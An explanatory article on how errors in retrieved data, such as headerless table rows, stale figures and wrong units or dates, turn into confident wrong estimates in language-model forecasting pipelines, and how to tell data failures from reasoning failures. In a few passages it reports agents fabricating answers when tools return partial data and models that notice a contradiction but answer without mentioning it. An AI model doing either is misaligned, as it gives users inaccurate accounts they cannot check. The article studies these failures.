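# How errors in retrieved data become confident wrong estimates in language model pipelines

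## What a language model estimation pipeline does

In a language model estimation pipeline, a language model looks up data, reasons over them and outputs a probability or a quantity. The model's training text ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so it doesn't cover recent facts such as a firm's sales this quarter. Developers therefore connect the model to a search engine, have it read the results, and usually apply a statistical correction to its answer before anyone uses it.

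Most published work on such pipelines is about forecasting, because the outcome eventually becomes known and anyone can then grade the estimate. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecasting agent as any system in which a language model contributes to a scored prediction of something nobody has yet observed. This includes a model answering a single prompt on its own as well as systems that search the open web over many steps.

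An estimation pipeline looks simple to a customer. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, Scott Alexander asked a forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely US respiratory infections were to halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% and attached 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Most customers probably wouldn't open all the sources.

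Take a smaller case, an invented one. Someone asks a pipeline whether a firm will deliver at least 50,000 units this quarter, and the answer turns out to be no. On correct data the pipeline outputs 0.30, a 30% chance. But suppose the search brings back a piece of a table that has lost its header, and the model takes a production figure for deliveries. Now the output is 0.75. The production figure is true as far as it goes: the firm did make that many units, but making them isn't delivering them. (Both probabilities are raw outputs, before any statistical correction.)

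### From question to answer

The investment firm Bridgewater built a pipeline that *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes in enough detail to follow a question all the way through.

The question must have an answer that can be checked against an outcome. "Will the firm deliver at least 50,000 units this quarter?" works if everyone knows which published figure will be used to check it, while "Will the firm do well?" is too vague. The AIA Forecaster takes only yes-or-no questions about whether something will happen by a given date, though a similar pipeline could in principle estimate a quantity.

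The system then starts several agents on the same question, ten in most of the reported experiments. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools such as a search engine. Each agent works alone and bases each new query on the results of its earlier ones. Alur and colleagues describe the process as a chain in which the question leads to a first batch of evidence, that batch leads to a second, and so on until the agent settles on a probability. A wrong figure in the first batch is one item of evidence among many, but it can also change what the agent searches for next.

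Search tools can fail to read a page or return information from the wrong date. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that agents still can't read some web pages that people read easily, and JavaScript is a particular obstacle. Alur and colleagues asked a search provider about the stock of Tapestry, a fashion company, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The reply included a price from July 2025, which the provider had picked up from a live widget on a web page. A leak like this makes a forecaster look more accurate than it is in a test on past events. The same confusion about dates can also make an outdated figure look current when the question is live.

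The model then has to extract facts from the retrieved text, including each number, the quantity it measures, its units and its date. Some systems do this more explicitly than others. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents a forecaster in which the model rewrites a short record at every step, with its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The error in the deliveries example occurs at this stage. Without the header that marked the row as production, the model labels the number "deliveries", and every later step relies on that label.

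In the reasoning step, the model turns the facts into a probability. It usually looks for a base rate, such as how often similar firms hit such a target, and adjusts it for the particulars of the case. In the respiratory infections case, the 7% estimate depended on four conditions all holding: progress against more than 200 viruses, regulatory approval in time, wide adoption, and some way of measuring the drop.

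The same agent often produces different probabilities when it is run twice on the same question. Alur and colleagues attribute this to missed information, too much weight on a wrong base rate, and randomness in the model's output. The AIA Forecaster therefore combines its runs using another model, called the supervisor. The supervisor reads the agents' written reasoning, identifies where they disagree, and runs further searches to resolve the disagreements. It then outputs a revised probability and rates its confidence in the revision as high, medium or low. The system uses the revision if confidence is high and the simple average of the runs otherwise. This method beat simple averaging in Alur and colleagues' tests. Murphy's system has no supervisor and averages five runs.

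The pipeline's last step before it outputs a single number is calibration, a statistical correction meant to bring raw outputs into line with how often such events happen. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5, so the AIA Forecaster applies Platt scaling, which in this case pushes each probability further from 0.5.

Other leading systems have much the same structure. Cassi, for instance, breaks a question into sub-questions, retrieves recent material, filters it for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described this pipeline in July 2026, when Cassi ranked first on the institute's public benchmark.

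### Putting a score on a probability

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event on a scale from 0 to 1. Among many questions given a forecast of 0.30, about three in ten should turn out yes.

Log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are often easier to work with because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of zero. The headerless table moved the deliveries estimate from 0.30 to 0.75, or from about −0.85 to about 1.10 in log odds. That increase of 1.95 multiplies the odds by seven.

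The usual grade is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The firm missed its 50,000, so a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09 and a forecast of 0.75 scores 0.5625. The score for a set of questions is the mean of the individual scores. Answering 0.5 to every question scores exactly 0.25, so a forecaster with a worse score would have done better by giving that answer every time.

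The same pipeline gives 0.30 on correct data, which shows that the 0.75 is a mistake. One bad score alone proves little, because an event with a true probability of 0.75 still fails to happen one time in four.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If 200 events each get a forecast of 0.70, about 140 of them should happen. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts of similar confidence and averages the gap in each group between the stated confidence and the share that came true, weighted by group size. For example, a model might give 60 events a probability of 0.80 and another 40 a probability of 0.30. If 42 events in the first group happen (70%) and 12 in the second (30%), the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

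### How much rides on the search

In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested their forecaster on live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The answers weren't known yet, so the forecaster couldn't find them by searching. Every night for a week, they drew 250 open questions at random and ran the forecaster with and without search, never showing it market prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The table gives the Brier scores on those 64, on the markets still open, and on older questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

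| Questions | With search | Without search | Market price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 live markets that closed | 0.1002 | 0.3609 | 0.1111 |
| 1,750 live markets, graded against the market price | 0.0522 | 0.0910 | – |
| ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.096 |

Without search, the model scored 0.3609, much worse than the score of about 0.25 expected from a forecaster that lacked information and whose outputs reflected that. The model's probabilities must have been well on the wrong side of 0.5 for many of the questions. The square root of the score gives a rough sense of the typical miss, which was 0.60 without search and 0.32 with it.

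The size of that gap is uncertain. The authors say that sixty-four markets are too few to tell the searching forecaster apart from the market price, and the gap was far narrower on ForecastBench. Timing probably explains part of the difference. The system's default model, OpenAI's o3, has a knowledge cutoff no later than May 2024. The ForecastBench questions date from that summer, while the live questions came more than a year later, so the model's memory alone would have been a much poorer guide to the live questions.

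Access to a search tool doesn't guarantee much better forecasts. On a wider set of ForecastBench questions, the forecaster scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1217 when it had to write three queries in advance for the weaker of two search providers (lower is better). It scored 0.1140 when it used the better provider and could follow up on what it found.

Murphy removed components from his own system one at a time and measured the change in its Brier Index, $100 \times (1-\sqrt{\text{mean Brier score}})$, where higher is better and always forecasting 0.5 earns 50. Removing web search lowered the score by 8.4 points on questions from prediction markets, but by only 0.7 on questions about published data series, such as share prices, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The system still had tools that fetched data directly for the data series questions, and removing those tools instead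 of web search lowered the score on these questions by 2.8 points. Accuracy seems to depend on whichever channel carries the relevant data.

These experiments all remove data and none introduces false data, so they show how heavily the output depends on the search but not how a misread table affects it.

### Good on average, wrong on a group

Averaged over many questions, the best of these systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The newest comparison, from 1 December, is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

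The Forecasting Research Institute also found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, though it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, which suggests that the model was largely copying them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that the systems match superforecasters on traditional questions and asks how quickly that parity decays on other kinds, such as conditional ones.

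A predictor can do well on average and still fail badly in particular cases, and calibration is especially easy to achieve on average. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that a predictor that always outputs the overall average is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who answers 0.30 every morning has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. The paper also describes a predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but miscalibrated for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to change the overall error much.

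Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pipeline answers 1,000 questions with a probability of 0.70, and 700 of the events happen. Its calibration is perfect overall, with an ECE of zero. But 50 of the answers rest on table fragments without headers, and only 15 of those 50 events (30%) happen, against 685 of the other 950. The pipeline's Brier score on the 50 is 0.37, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. Its score over all 1,000 questions is a respectable 0.21, and the ECE does not reveal the problem either.

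*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, warns that pooling subject areas can hide large differences in calibration between them.

One remedy is a stricter standard than overall calibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated, within some tolerance, on every group in a chosen collection. The paper's motivating case is a predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half, which can be calibrated over the whole population while treating two clearly identifiable groups exactly alike. But the groups must be identifiable. If a pipeline keeps no record of which figures came from headerless tables, nobody can pick out those 50 answers to check them.

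## Data failures and reasoning failures: where the line runs

A wrong estimate can come from faulty reasoning or from bad data, and logicians distinguish the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. *Philosophy 112*, a page from a logic course, describes a sound argument as good reasoning from good information.

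The model in the deliveries example could argue that the firm delivered every unit counted in this row, that the row counts more than half the target, and that the firm has therefore delivered more than half its target. This argument is valid but unsound, because the row counts production, not deliveries. The conclusion could still be true or false. Most of the units may be sitting in a yard, or the firm may have shipped enough of last quarter's stock to pass the halfway mark. Checking whether the answer is right therefore can't, on its own, establish whether the reasoning was valid or the data were correct.

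Unlike a deduction, an estimate can follow from flawless reasoning and complete data and still give 0.30 to an event that goes on to happen. But one can still distinguish data failures from reasoning failures by asking what the pipeline would have output from other inputs. A data failure is a wrong output that would have been right, or much closer, if the same reasoning had started from correct and complete inputs. A reasoning failure is a wrong output that persists when the inputs are correct and sufficient.

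The test for a data failure is to correct only the inputs while keeping the model, its instructions and all the later steps fixed. "The same reasoning" means the same procedure, since a model that reads a different number will write different sentences about it. The deliveries estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.30 when the table has its header, so the error is a data failure. If the estimate had stayed at 0.75 with the correct inputs, the failure would have been in the reasoning. A fall to 0.55 would suggest that both contributed.

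Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want an executed counterfactual as evidence for any claim about why an agent failed. They object to labels that a judge assigns by reading a finished transcript, because a reader can't tell a cause from something that accompanied the failure.

Such readings can also be unstable. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 deliberately ambiguous failures and asked whether the agent or its circumstances were at fault. Each model judged every case twice, once as the agent reviewing its own work and once as an outside auditor. In the 100 cases where agents worked with other agents, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict 26 times and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 39 times. They mostly blamed circumstances when playing the agent and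 blamed the agent when playing the auditor.

Li and colleagues used a firmer rule for their training data. A failure is external if the necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was sufficient and the answer was still wrong. This is close to the definitions above, but it doesn't depend on what the model would have done with the missing evidence. If a model lacks the right row and also can't subtract, the rule labels the failure external. The counterfactual definition makes it a reasoning failure, because the model would have been wrong even with the right row.

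### Kinds of input error

There are at least seven ways for an input to go wrong. In the deliveries question they might look like this:

| Input error | Deliveries example |
|---|---|
| False | A news report gives the wrong number of deliveries |
| Stale | The search finds a delivery target that the firm has since cut |
| Missing | The search never finds the notice of a three-week port strike |
| Fragmented | A table row arrives without the header that marks it as production |
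| Wrong entity or event | The figure belongs to a rival with a similar name |
| Wrong unit or definition | The count includes units lent to the firm's own dealers |
| Wrong date | Last year's third quarter passes for this year's |

There are published cases of all seven. For false inputs, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that altered the search results 14 models received. Without searching, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the altered results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that had gone up on a rocket but never orbited.

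An input can be false even when its source is correct. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) converted the finance accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat from PDF to text. The conversion put some decimal points in the table cell below their digits, so an interest rate printed as 11.00 per cent came out as 1100.

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) presents a system that forecasts the outcomes of announced takeovers, and lists some of its worst errors, including cases of stale and missing inputs. For one deal, the prompt described a bid that had lapsed in 2019 and left out the live offer from 2025. The system gave a 20% chance of a positive outcome, and the deal completed. For another, the prompt omitted a shareholder whose stake of over 30% made acceptance implausible. The system gave an 81% chance, and the deal failed. In both cases the reasoning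 was coherent given the prompt. GPT-5 assigned the causes by reading the cases, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the forecasts with corrected inputs. However, the researchers did edit the context of one other deal by hand, and adding a major shareholder's opposition lowered the forecast from 82% to 54%.

Sometimes the source contains the needed material, but a tool fails to extract it. *FinVeriQA* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about company filings, reports that the system's first extractor returned 40 characters for the risk section of NVIDIA's annual report. Every section heading appears twice in such a report, first in the table of contents and then above the section itself, and the extractor had stopped at the first. The corrected version returned 114,916 characters.

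Fragmented inputs are harder to spot because the model still receives something usable. The Gujarat accounts run to 780 pages and give some figures in lakh (100,000) and others in crore (10 million). The unit is typically stated 13 lines above the figure. Search systems usually cut documents into chunks, and when Tamang and colleagues split the accounts into 800-character chunks, 67.4% of the chunks with figures had no unit. A model given one of these chunks gets a plausible number that could be off by a factor of 100. The researchers then wrote a chunker that copied the headers into each chunk. With 2,000-character chunks, this reduced the share without units from 18.0% to 0.3%, but 28.9% of the chunks still didn't show which fiscal year their figures belonged to.

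Agents respond differently to missing data and partial data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four agents on 2,100 runs with deliberate tool faults. Agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused access outright, but they fabricated an answer in up to 38% of runs when it returned partial data.

A retrieved figure can be correct but attached to the wrong entity. In an example from Tao and Yin's *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), an agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount, $450,000, but attributes it to Store A instead of Store B. Searches can also return passages from the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) ran a standard search over 362 similar legal documents, and over 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong one.

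A single wrong word can change a figure's units. In one case from *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that reads documents, a chart in millions of dollars ends up with the label "USD thousands". Definitions are trickier, because two sources can define a figure differently and both be right. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) compared company filings with what an agent found on the open web. One company's administrative expenses were $10.1 million in its filing and $76.3 million on the web, where the figure included discontinued operations. Another company's earnings per share were −$0.12 in its filing and −$30.92 on the web, which the paper attributes to changes in the number of shares.

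Wrong dates can mislead even when every number is right. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, tested whether Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, could identify which economic statistics were available on a given day without using a search tool. The model had to assume it was 5 p.m. on a particular date and name the latest month for which, say, consumer price data had come out. The researchers asked ten times per simulated day for each of 13 monthly indicators, over 60 weeks starting in January 2014.

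On 20.2% of days, more than half the answers for at least one indicator cited data that hadn't been released yet. Consumer prices had the highest rate of any single indicator, at under 7% of days, but the combined rate was higher because the errors fell on different days for different indicators. In early January 2015, for example, the model was confident that the December jobs report was out. The report would normally have appeared on the 2nd, but that month it came out on the 9th. The opposite mistake, citing an old release when a newer one was available, was even more common.

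The model also mixed different versions of the same statistic. Statisticians revise GDP growth estimates after their first release. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised figures, the answers behaved like a weighted average, with a weight of about 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the original.

The seven kinds overlap. In the deliveries example, the input is fragmented, and the model then reads it using the wrong definition. It helps to name an error by the state of the input the model received, because a label based on the final answer can hide the cause. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, has a "time mismatch" label for answers that use the wrong period. An answer could get that label because the model picked the wrong column from a complete table, which is a reasoning failure, or because the model received only the wrong column, which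 is a data failure.

### Hard cases

*Pre-Mortem and Sanity Check*, a blog post about building a forecasting bot, describes a hypothetical bot that gives a 3% chance of snow in New York on 4 July. New York has about 12 snowy days a year, and 12 out of 365 is 3.3%. The base rate is true, so this looks more like a reasoning failure than a data failure. A rate for July would have led the bot to the right answer, but if its absence counted as a data failure, almost any mistake would count as one, since giving the bot the answer fixes nearly everything.

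"Sufficient" has to mean enough for a competent reader to reach a sound estimate. The question states the date, and any current language model has learned that New York's snow falls in the colder months, so this is a reasoning failure: the bot took its base rate from the wrong set of days. The same arithmetic would be a data failure if the model lacked that kind of background knowledge. For example, if the question were about an unfamiliar machine whose faults all happened to occur in winter, and the records gave only a yearly total, the error would come from the missing monthly breakdown.

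A model can also cause its own bad data by wording a query badly. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes two ways a search can miss needed passages. The query may use different words from the documents, or it may cover two companies and bring back passages about only one. The miss is a data failure for the step that turns passages into an estimate, but it is a reasoning failure for the step that wrote the query if a better query to the same search engine would have found the document.

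Anyone applying the definitions therefore has to say where "the reasoning" begins. Li and colleagues place its start after retrieval, which suits a pipeline with a separate search component. In the AIA Forecaster, one agent both searches and reads, so each query and each reading has to be judged separately.

Inputs should be judged correct and complete as of the day of the forecast, because if complete inputs included the future, every bad forecast would be a data failure. If the firm misstated its deliveries and every newspaper repeated the number, the input was false, and the result is a data failure even though nobody outside the firm could have known. But a consensus is often a forecast itself. If a market put the chance of an event at 80% and the event didn't happen, the report of the price was still true, and this may simply have been the one time in five when it doesn't happen. Deals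 decided by a shock that nobody could plausibly have foreseen are neither data failures nor reasoning failures, and the merger study puts them in a separate category, "structural limit".

Deferring to a consensus can still be poor reasoning if there is evidence against the consensus. The merger study also tested XGBoost, a standard statistical method, which relied heavily on the probability implied by market prices. On a Brier score balanced between good and bad outcomes, where lower is better, XGBoost scored 0.186 and an untuned GPT-4o scored 0.201. When the scoring gave more weight to deals that surprised the market, XGBoost scored worse than GPT-4o, 0.280 to 0.226.

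The false fact may also come from the model's memory, as in the Federal Reserve study. A model's memory and reasoning are in the same network, so nobody can easily replace one and keep the other, but a tester can put the correct release date in the prompt. If the answer is then right, the remembered fact acted like any other bad input, and it makes sense to call this a data failure with memory as the source. If the model ignores the supplied date, the failure is one of reasoning. The merger study instead classifies invented facts as "hallucination", separate from missing or incorrect context. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to repair, since a better search engine won't help a model that doesn't look things up.

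Crane and colleagues' results suggest that poor memory didn't cause all of the model's errors. Some of its outputs described a conservative approach to judging whether a release had happened. When the researchers prompted it to choose whichever answer was more likely than not, its accuracy improved for construction spending and got worse for consumer prices. Its memory was the same under both prompts, so some of the errors came from how it reasoned from a hazy memory.

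In the last hard case, either of two corrections would have been enough. Restoring the header brings the deliveries estimate down to 0.30. Suppose that having the model open the full table before using the row would do the same:

| | Model doesn't open the full table | Model opens the full table |
|---|---|---|
| Row without its header | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Row with its header | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Neither the missing header nor the missing check does any harm alone, but together they add 0.45. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-by-two design like this one to calculate an interaction effect, the part of the damage that neither fault produces alone. Here it is 0.75 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.45, which is the entire error, so splitting the blame equally between the two faults would be arbitrary.

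Corrections don't always overlap like this. Xiao and colleagues studied errors that spread through a chatbot's stored memory and through the user's later questions. Repairing the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, repairing the memory removed 70.2%, and repairing both removed 98.3%, almost exactly the sum of the two separate reductions.

By the definitions, the deliveries error is a data failure, because correct data fix it. A common convention in research on agents gives the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that several methods attribute a failure to the earliest step whose correction alone would turn it into success, and here that step is retrieval. *DeFA* (2026) has a model look for steps where a correct alternative was feasible and would have made the task succeed. If several qualify, it considers how directly each explains the failure. In one example, the errors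 ran from step 12 through step 16 to step 19, and DeFA chose step 16. Since these conventions can pick different steps, it is safer to report that both corrections work than to name a single cause.

### Should the model have noticed?

One could object that the data failure in the deliveries case was partly a reasoning failure. A good reasoner checks its inputs, and the model wouldn't have been misled if it had checked what the unlabelled row measured. The same objection would apply to every other data failure.

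Plenty of evidence supports the objection. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted errors that a careful reader could find from the table alone, such as a resting heart rate of 220 or an end time before the start time. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could run code, scored 100% on the clean tables, but its performance fell by 59% on the altered ones. Newer models make similar mistakes. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave eleven models the location log of someone on foot, with two entries about 7 km apart within ten minutes, a speed of roughly 42 km/h. None of the models challenged it, and some explained it away as "likely in transit".

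Models can also notice a problem and not mention it, and the resulting error is hard to attribute to the data alone. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found reasoning models that worked through a contradiction in the question at length and then answered without reporting it. Yang and colleagues saw this with a code tool that returned wrong results. In 88% to 96% of the runs in which two Qwen models passed on the wrong number, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict.

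But the objection goes too far, because some errors can't be detected from the material the model has. The wrongly attributed $450,000 is an ordinary revenue figure, and Tao and Yin point out that checking whether it falls in a sensible range won't catch the error. The model would have to go back to the original rows, and even that only works if the rows come back intact. In their experiments, when the tool kept corrupting its output, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. And if the firm itself misstated its deliveries, checking public sources wouldn't reveal it.

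It is therefore worth recording whether correct inputs would have fixed a failure and whether the model could have detected the error from the material it had. The model can detect an error without knowing the right value. Nothing in the headerless row indicates that the true label is "production", but the lack of any label is visible. Suppose that a careful analyst with the same fragment would have set the row aside and answered 0.40 from the remaining evidence. Then the pipeline could have avoided 0.35 of its 0.45 overshoot without any new data, but not the other 0.10.

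A good reasoner can't simply doubt everything, because suspicion can also reduce accuracy when the data is correct. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their internal knowledge. The models adopted false results less often, 67.6% of the time instead of 75.4%, but their accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

How much a model can detect also depends on what it already knows. Across all 14 models, Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted plausible false search results 68.0% of the time, but unrelated ones, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, only 12.6% of the time. Agents also adopted false results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. The models had the means to reject Albert II because they knew about Laika. A model whose training ended last year has no remembered figure for a firm's deliveries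 this quarter to compare with the retrieved one.

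## How often bad input is the cause

In 2024, several papers reported that language models could forecast as well as people or better. FutureSearch objected that the systems were often poor at finding information, and that even a perfect reasoner couldn't make a good forecast after a failed search. One of its examples was an estimate of ChatGPT's paying subscribers that confused the mobile app with the whole service. In another, a system made up the base rates for its simulations after its searches found nothing relevant. Those systems are now well out of date, and FutureSearch didn't measure how often such errors occurred, which researchers have since tried to do.

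Most published counts of how often bad input causes errors rely on a language model to read each failure and name a cause. Some cover only the worst errors, and some cover tasks other than forecasting. An ideal study would draw wrong forecasts at random, correct their inputs and rerun the pipeline to see how many errors disappear.

### Sorting errors by cause

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* provides the most direct count. Its system made 1,115 forecasts on 404 takeovers announced in 2025, often several per takeover on different dates. The researchers had GPT-5 assign a main cause to each of the 100 forecasts with the largest squared errors.

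| Main cause | Errors out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Missing, stale or incorrect context | 60 |
| Key fact in the prompt, but the model gave it too little weight | 20 |
| Right risks, wrong probability | 17 |
| Shock that nobody could plausibly have foreseen | 3 |
| Fact invented by the model | 0 |

If GPT-5 judged the errors correctly, the 60 context errors are data failures, and the 37 cases of underweighted facts and wrong probabilities are reasoning failures.

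In one of the 60, the system gave a 98% chance of a good outcome for shareholders, but the deal failed. The prompt lacked the terms of the offer, including a condition that holders of two-thirds of the shares accept. Another deal was given 95% and also failed. Its prompt left out a clause that ended the merger automatically if payouts to shareholders who demanded an appraisal exceeded a cap. A missing fact could also make the estimate too low. The system gave 7% to a deal that its prompt described as an unsigned rumour, but the deal had been formally announced on the day of the forecast and was later completed. According to the paper, the reasoning in such cases was coherent, and one public fact would have reversed the conclusion.

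The figure of 60 is probably higher than it would be for a live pipeline. The researchers had turned off web search so that the system couldn't find out how the takeovers ended, and they say it would have filled some of the gaps. The 100 errors also come from fewer than 100 takeovers. With nearly three forecasts per takeover on average, one missing document could account for several errors.

Hindsight is another problem, because once a deal has collapsed, one can usually find an earlier document that pointed that way. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong on one in twenty of its 95% forecasts, and those failures will be among its worst errors. GPT-5 attributed only three cases to unforeseeable shocks, so some of the 60 may be bad luck for which it found a plausible explanation.

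The sample also provides little information about ordinary errors. If the labels are right, at least 60 of the 1,115 forecasts, or about 5%, went badly wrong because of bad context, but nobody classified the 1,015 forecasts outside the sample.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified every error, but it tested factual questions, not forecasts. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. The chatbots got 88% right and made 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of the errors, the search found nothing adequate. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the answer came from English-language reports that gave it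 as 10–12%. Only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the correct source, and 8.2% came from the model overriding what it had retrieved.

Together the two kinds of search error make up 71.5% of the errors, but the questions almost guarantee a high share. Each one asks for a detail from a particular news story, such as a figure or a place, so there is little to reason about once the chatbot has found the story. GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, made about 43% of the errors. Three language models assigned the causes, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. Suzgun and colleagues add that the model itself causes some of the retrieval errors, because it writes the queries and chooses among the sources.

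The share of failures caused by bad input can vary greatly with the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts the failed runs of research agents by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, about 78% of failures started with a poor choice of search direction. On GAIA, a set of more general assistant tasks, the figure was around 6%, and more of the failures arose when the agent assembled its answer.

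Reasoning failures seem to dominate on some tasks. In *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a test of long research tasks involving both images and text, failures were concentrated where models overrode the evidence with prior knowledge or drew conclusions that their reasoning didn't support. The paper warns that its failure labels, which another language model assigned, describe how often each type of failure occurred and don't establish the causes.

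A forecasting bot can go wrong at the search stage even on a question that looks simple. The blog post *One Shot Is Not Enough* describes a bot that had to estimate the probability that the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases between 24 February and 1 May 2026. The bot found that the court takes 65 to 75 cases a term over about 40 weeks. It multiplied the weekly rate by 9.5 weeks, expected 15 to 18 cases, and answered 76.4%. But the court takes most of its cases at other times of year, and the bot's builder thinks 10–15% would have been about right. Two weeks before the period ended, the court had taken three cases.

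The bot's arithmetic would have been fine if the court took cases at a steady rate. But it had only one round of searches and couldn't read PDFs, the format of the court's records, so it missed the seasonal pattern. The builder later reviewed a dozen poor forecasts, but chose ones where better search seemed likely to help, so the review can't show how common the problem is.

### When searching helps and when it hurts

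Another approach is to have the same model answer the same question with and without search. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, using agents built on eight recent models. They asked 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let the agents search only material published before that date. The outcomes were known by the time of the study.

Search improved the average score of every model. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate with search, improved its Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.17. But search made the estimates less accurate on some questions, which the averages hide. For each question, the researchers averaged the Brier score over the models and checked whether it was above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

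| | With search, 0.25 or lower | With search, above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Without search, 0.25 or lower | 159 questions | 11 questions |
| Without search, above 0.25 | 41 questions | 76 questions |

Search corrected the forecasts on 41 questions and misled the agents on 11. On another 76, the forecasts were worse than a constant 50% with or without search, and on 28 of those, no model beat the constant forecast.

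Seven of the 11 misled questions were about finance, although only 77 of the 287 questions were. Search still improved finance forecasts more than average. The paper doesn't explain what went wrong on those seven. The researchers traced eight questions in detail, using an earlier run, and their example of a misleading search is about a rocket.

The question was whether India's space agency would launch its uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission by 15 September. With access only to an archive of news and Wikipedia pages, every model gave the launch a probability of 0.40 or less. With web search, four models gave between 0.50 and 0.75. Two of those four cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, despite more recent guidance from the head of the programme that the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. The mission did not launch by the deadline. The bad report came from the search,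 but the two models also had the better evidence and gave it too little weight.

In another case, the search returned a consensus that was wrong. The agents estimated the probability that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. All of them gave probabilities between 0.72 and 0.99, with or without search. The searches found industry forecasts well above the threshold, and the agents that also found lower forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes. The film earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast.

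Nobody had published a correct forecast, so more searching couldn't have found one, and it is hard to call this a data failure. A probability of 0.99 looks too high for an event that depended on box-office forecasts being right, but 0.72 may have been reasonable.

The agents also applied correct evidence to the wrong case. One question asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The models found that a gold coin would take months to produce and applied that timeline to every Trump coin. After searching, no model gave the release a probability above 0.35. The Mint then released a $1 coin on a fast track it hadn't announced.

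This resembles the deliveries example, except that the fragment there had lost the label that would have revealed the mistake. Here, the facts about the gold coin were true and correctly labeled, so applying them to a different coin was an error of reasoning, although the lack of news about the $1 coin also contributed.

The 76 questions that stayed above 0.25 aren't all mistakes either. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to the likelier outcome of every question would still score 0.49 on about 30% of them. The agents with search scored above 0.25 on 87 of 287 questions, also about 30%. Some of those 87 must be bad luck, but the scores alone don't show which. Each model also answered each question only once per setting, so a few questions may have scored above 0.25 by chance.

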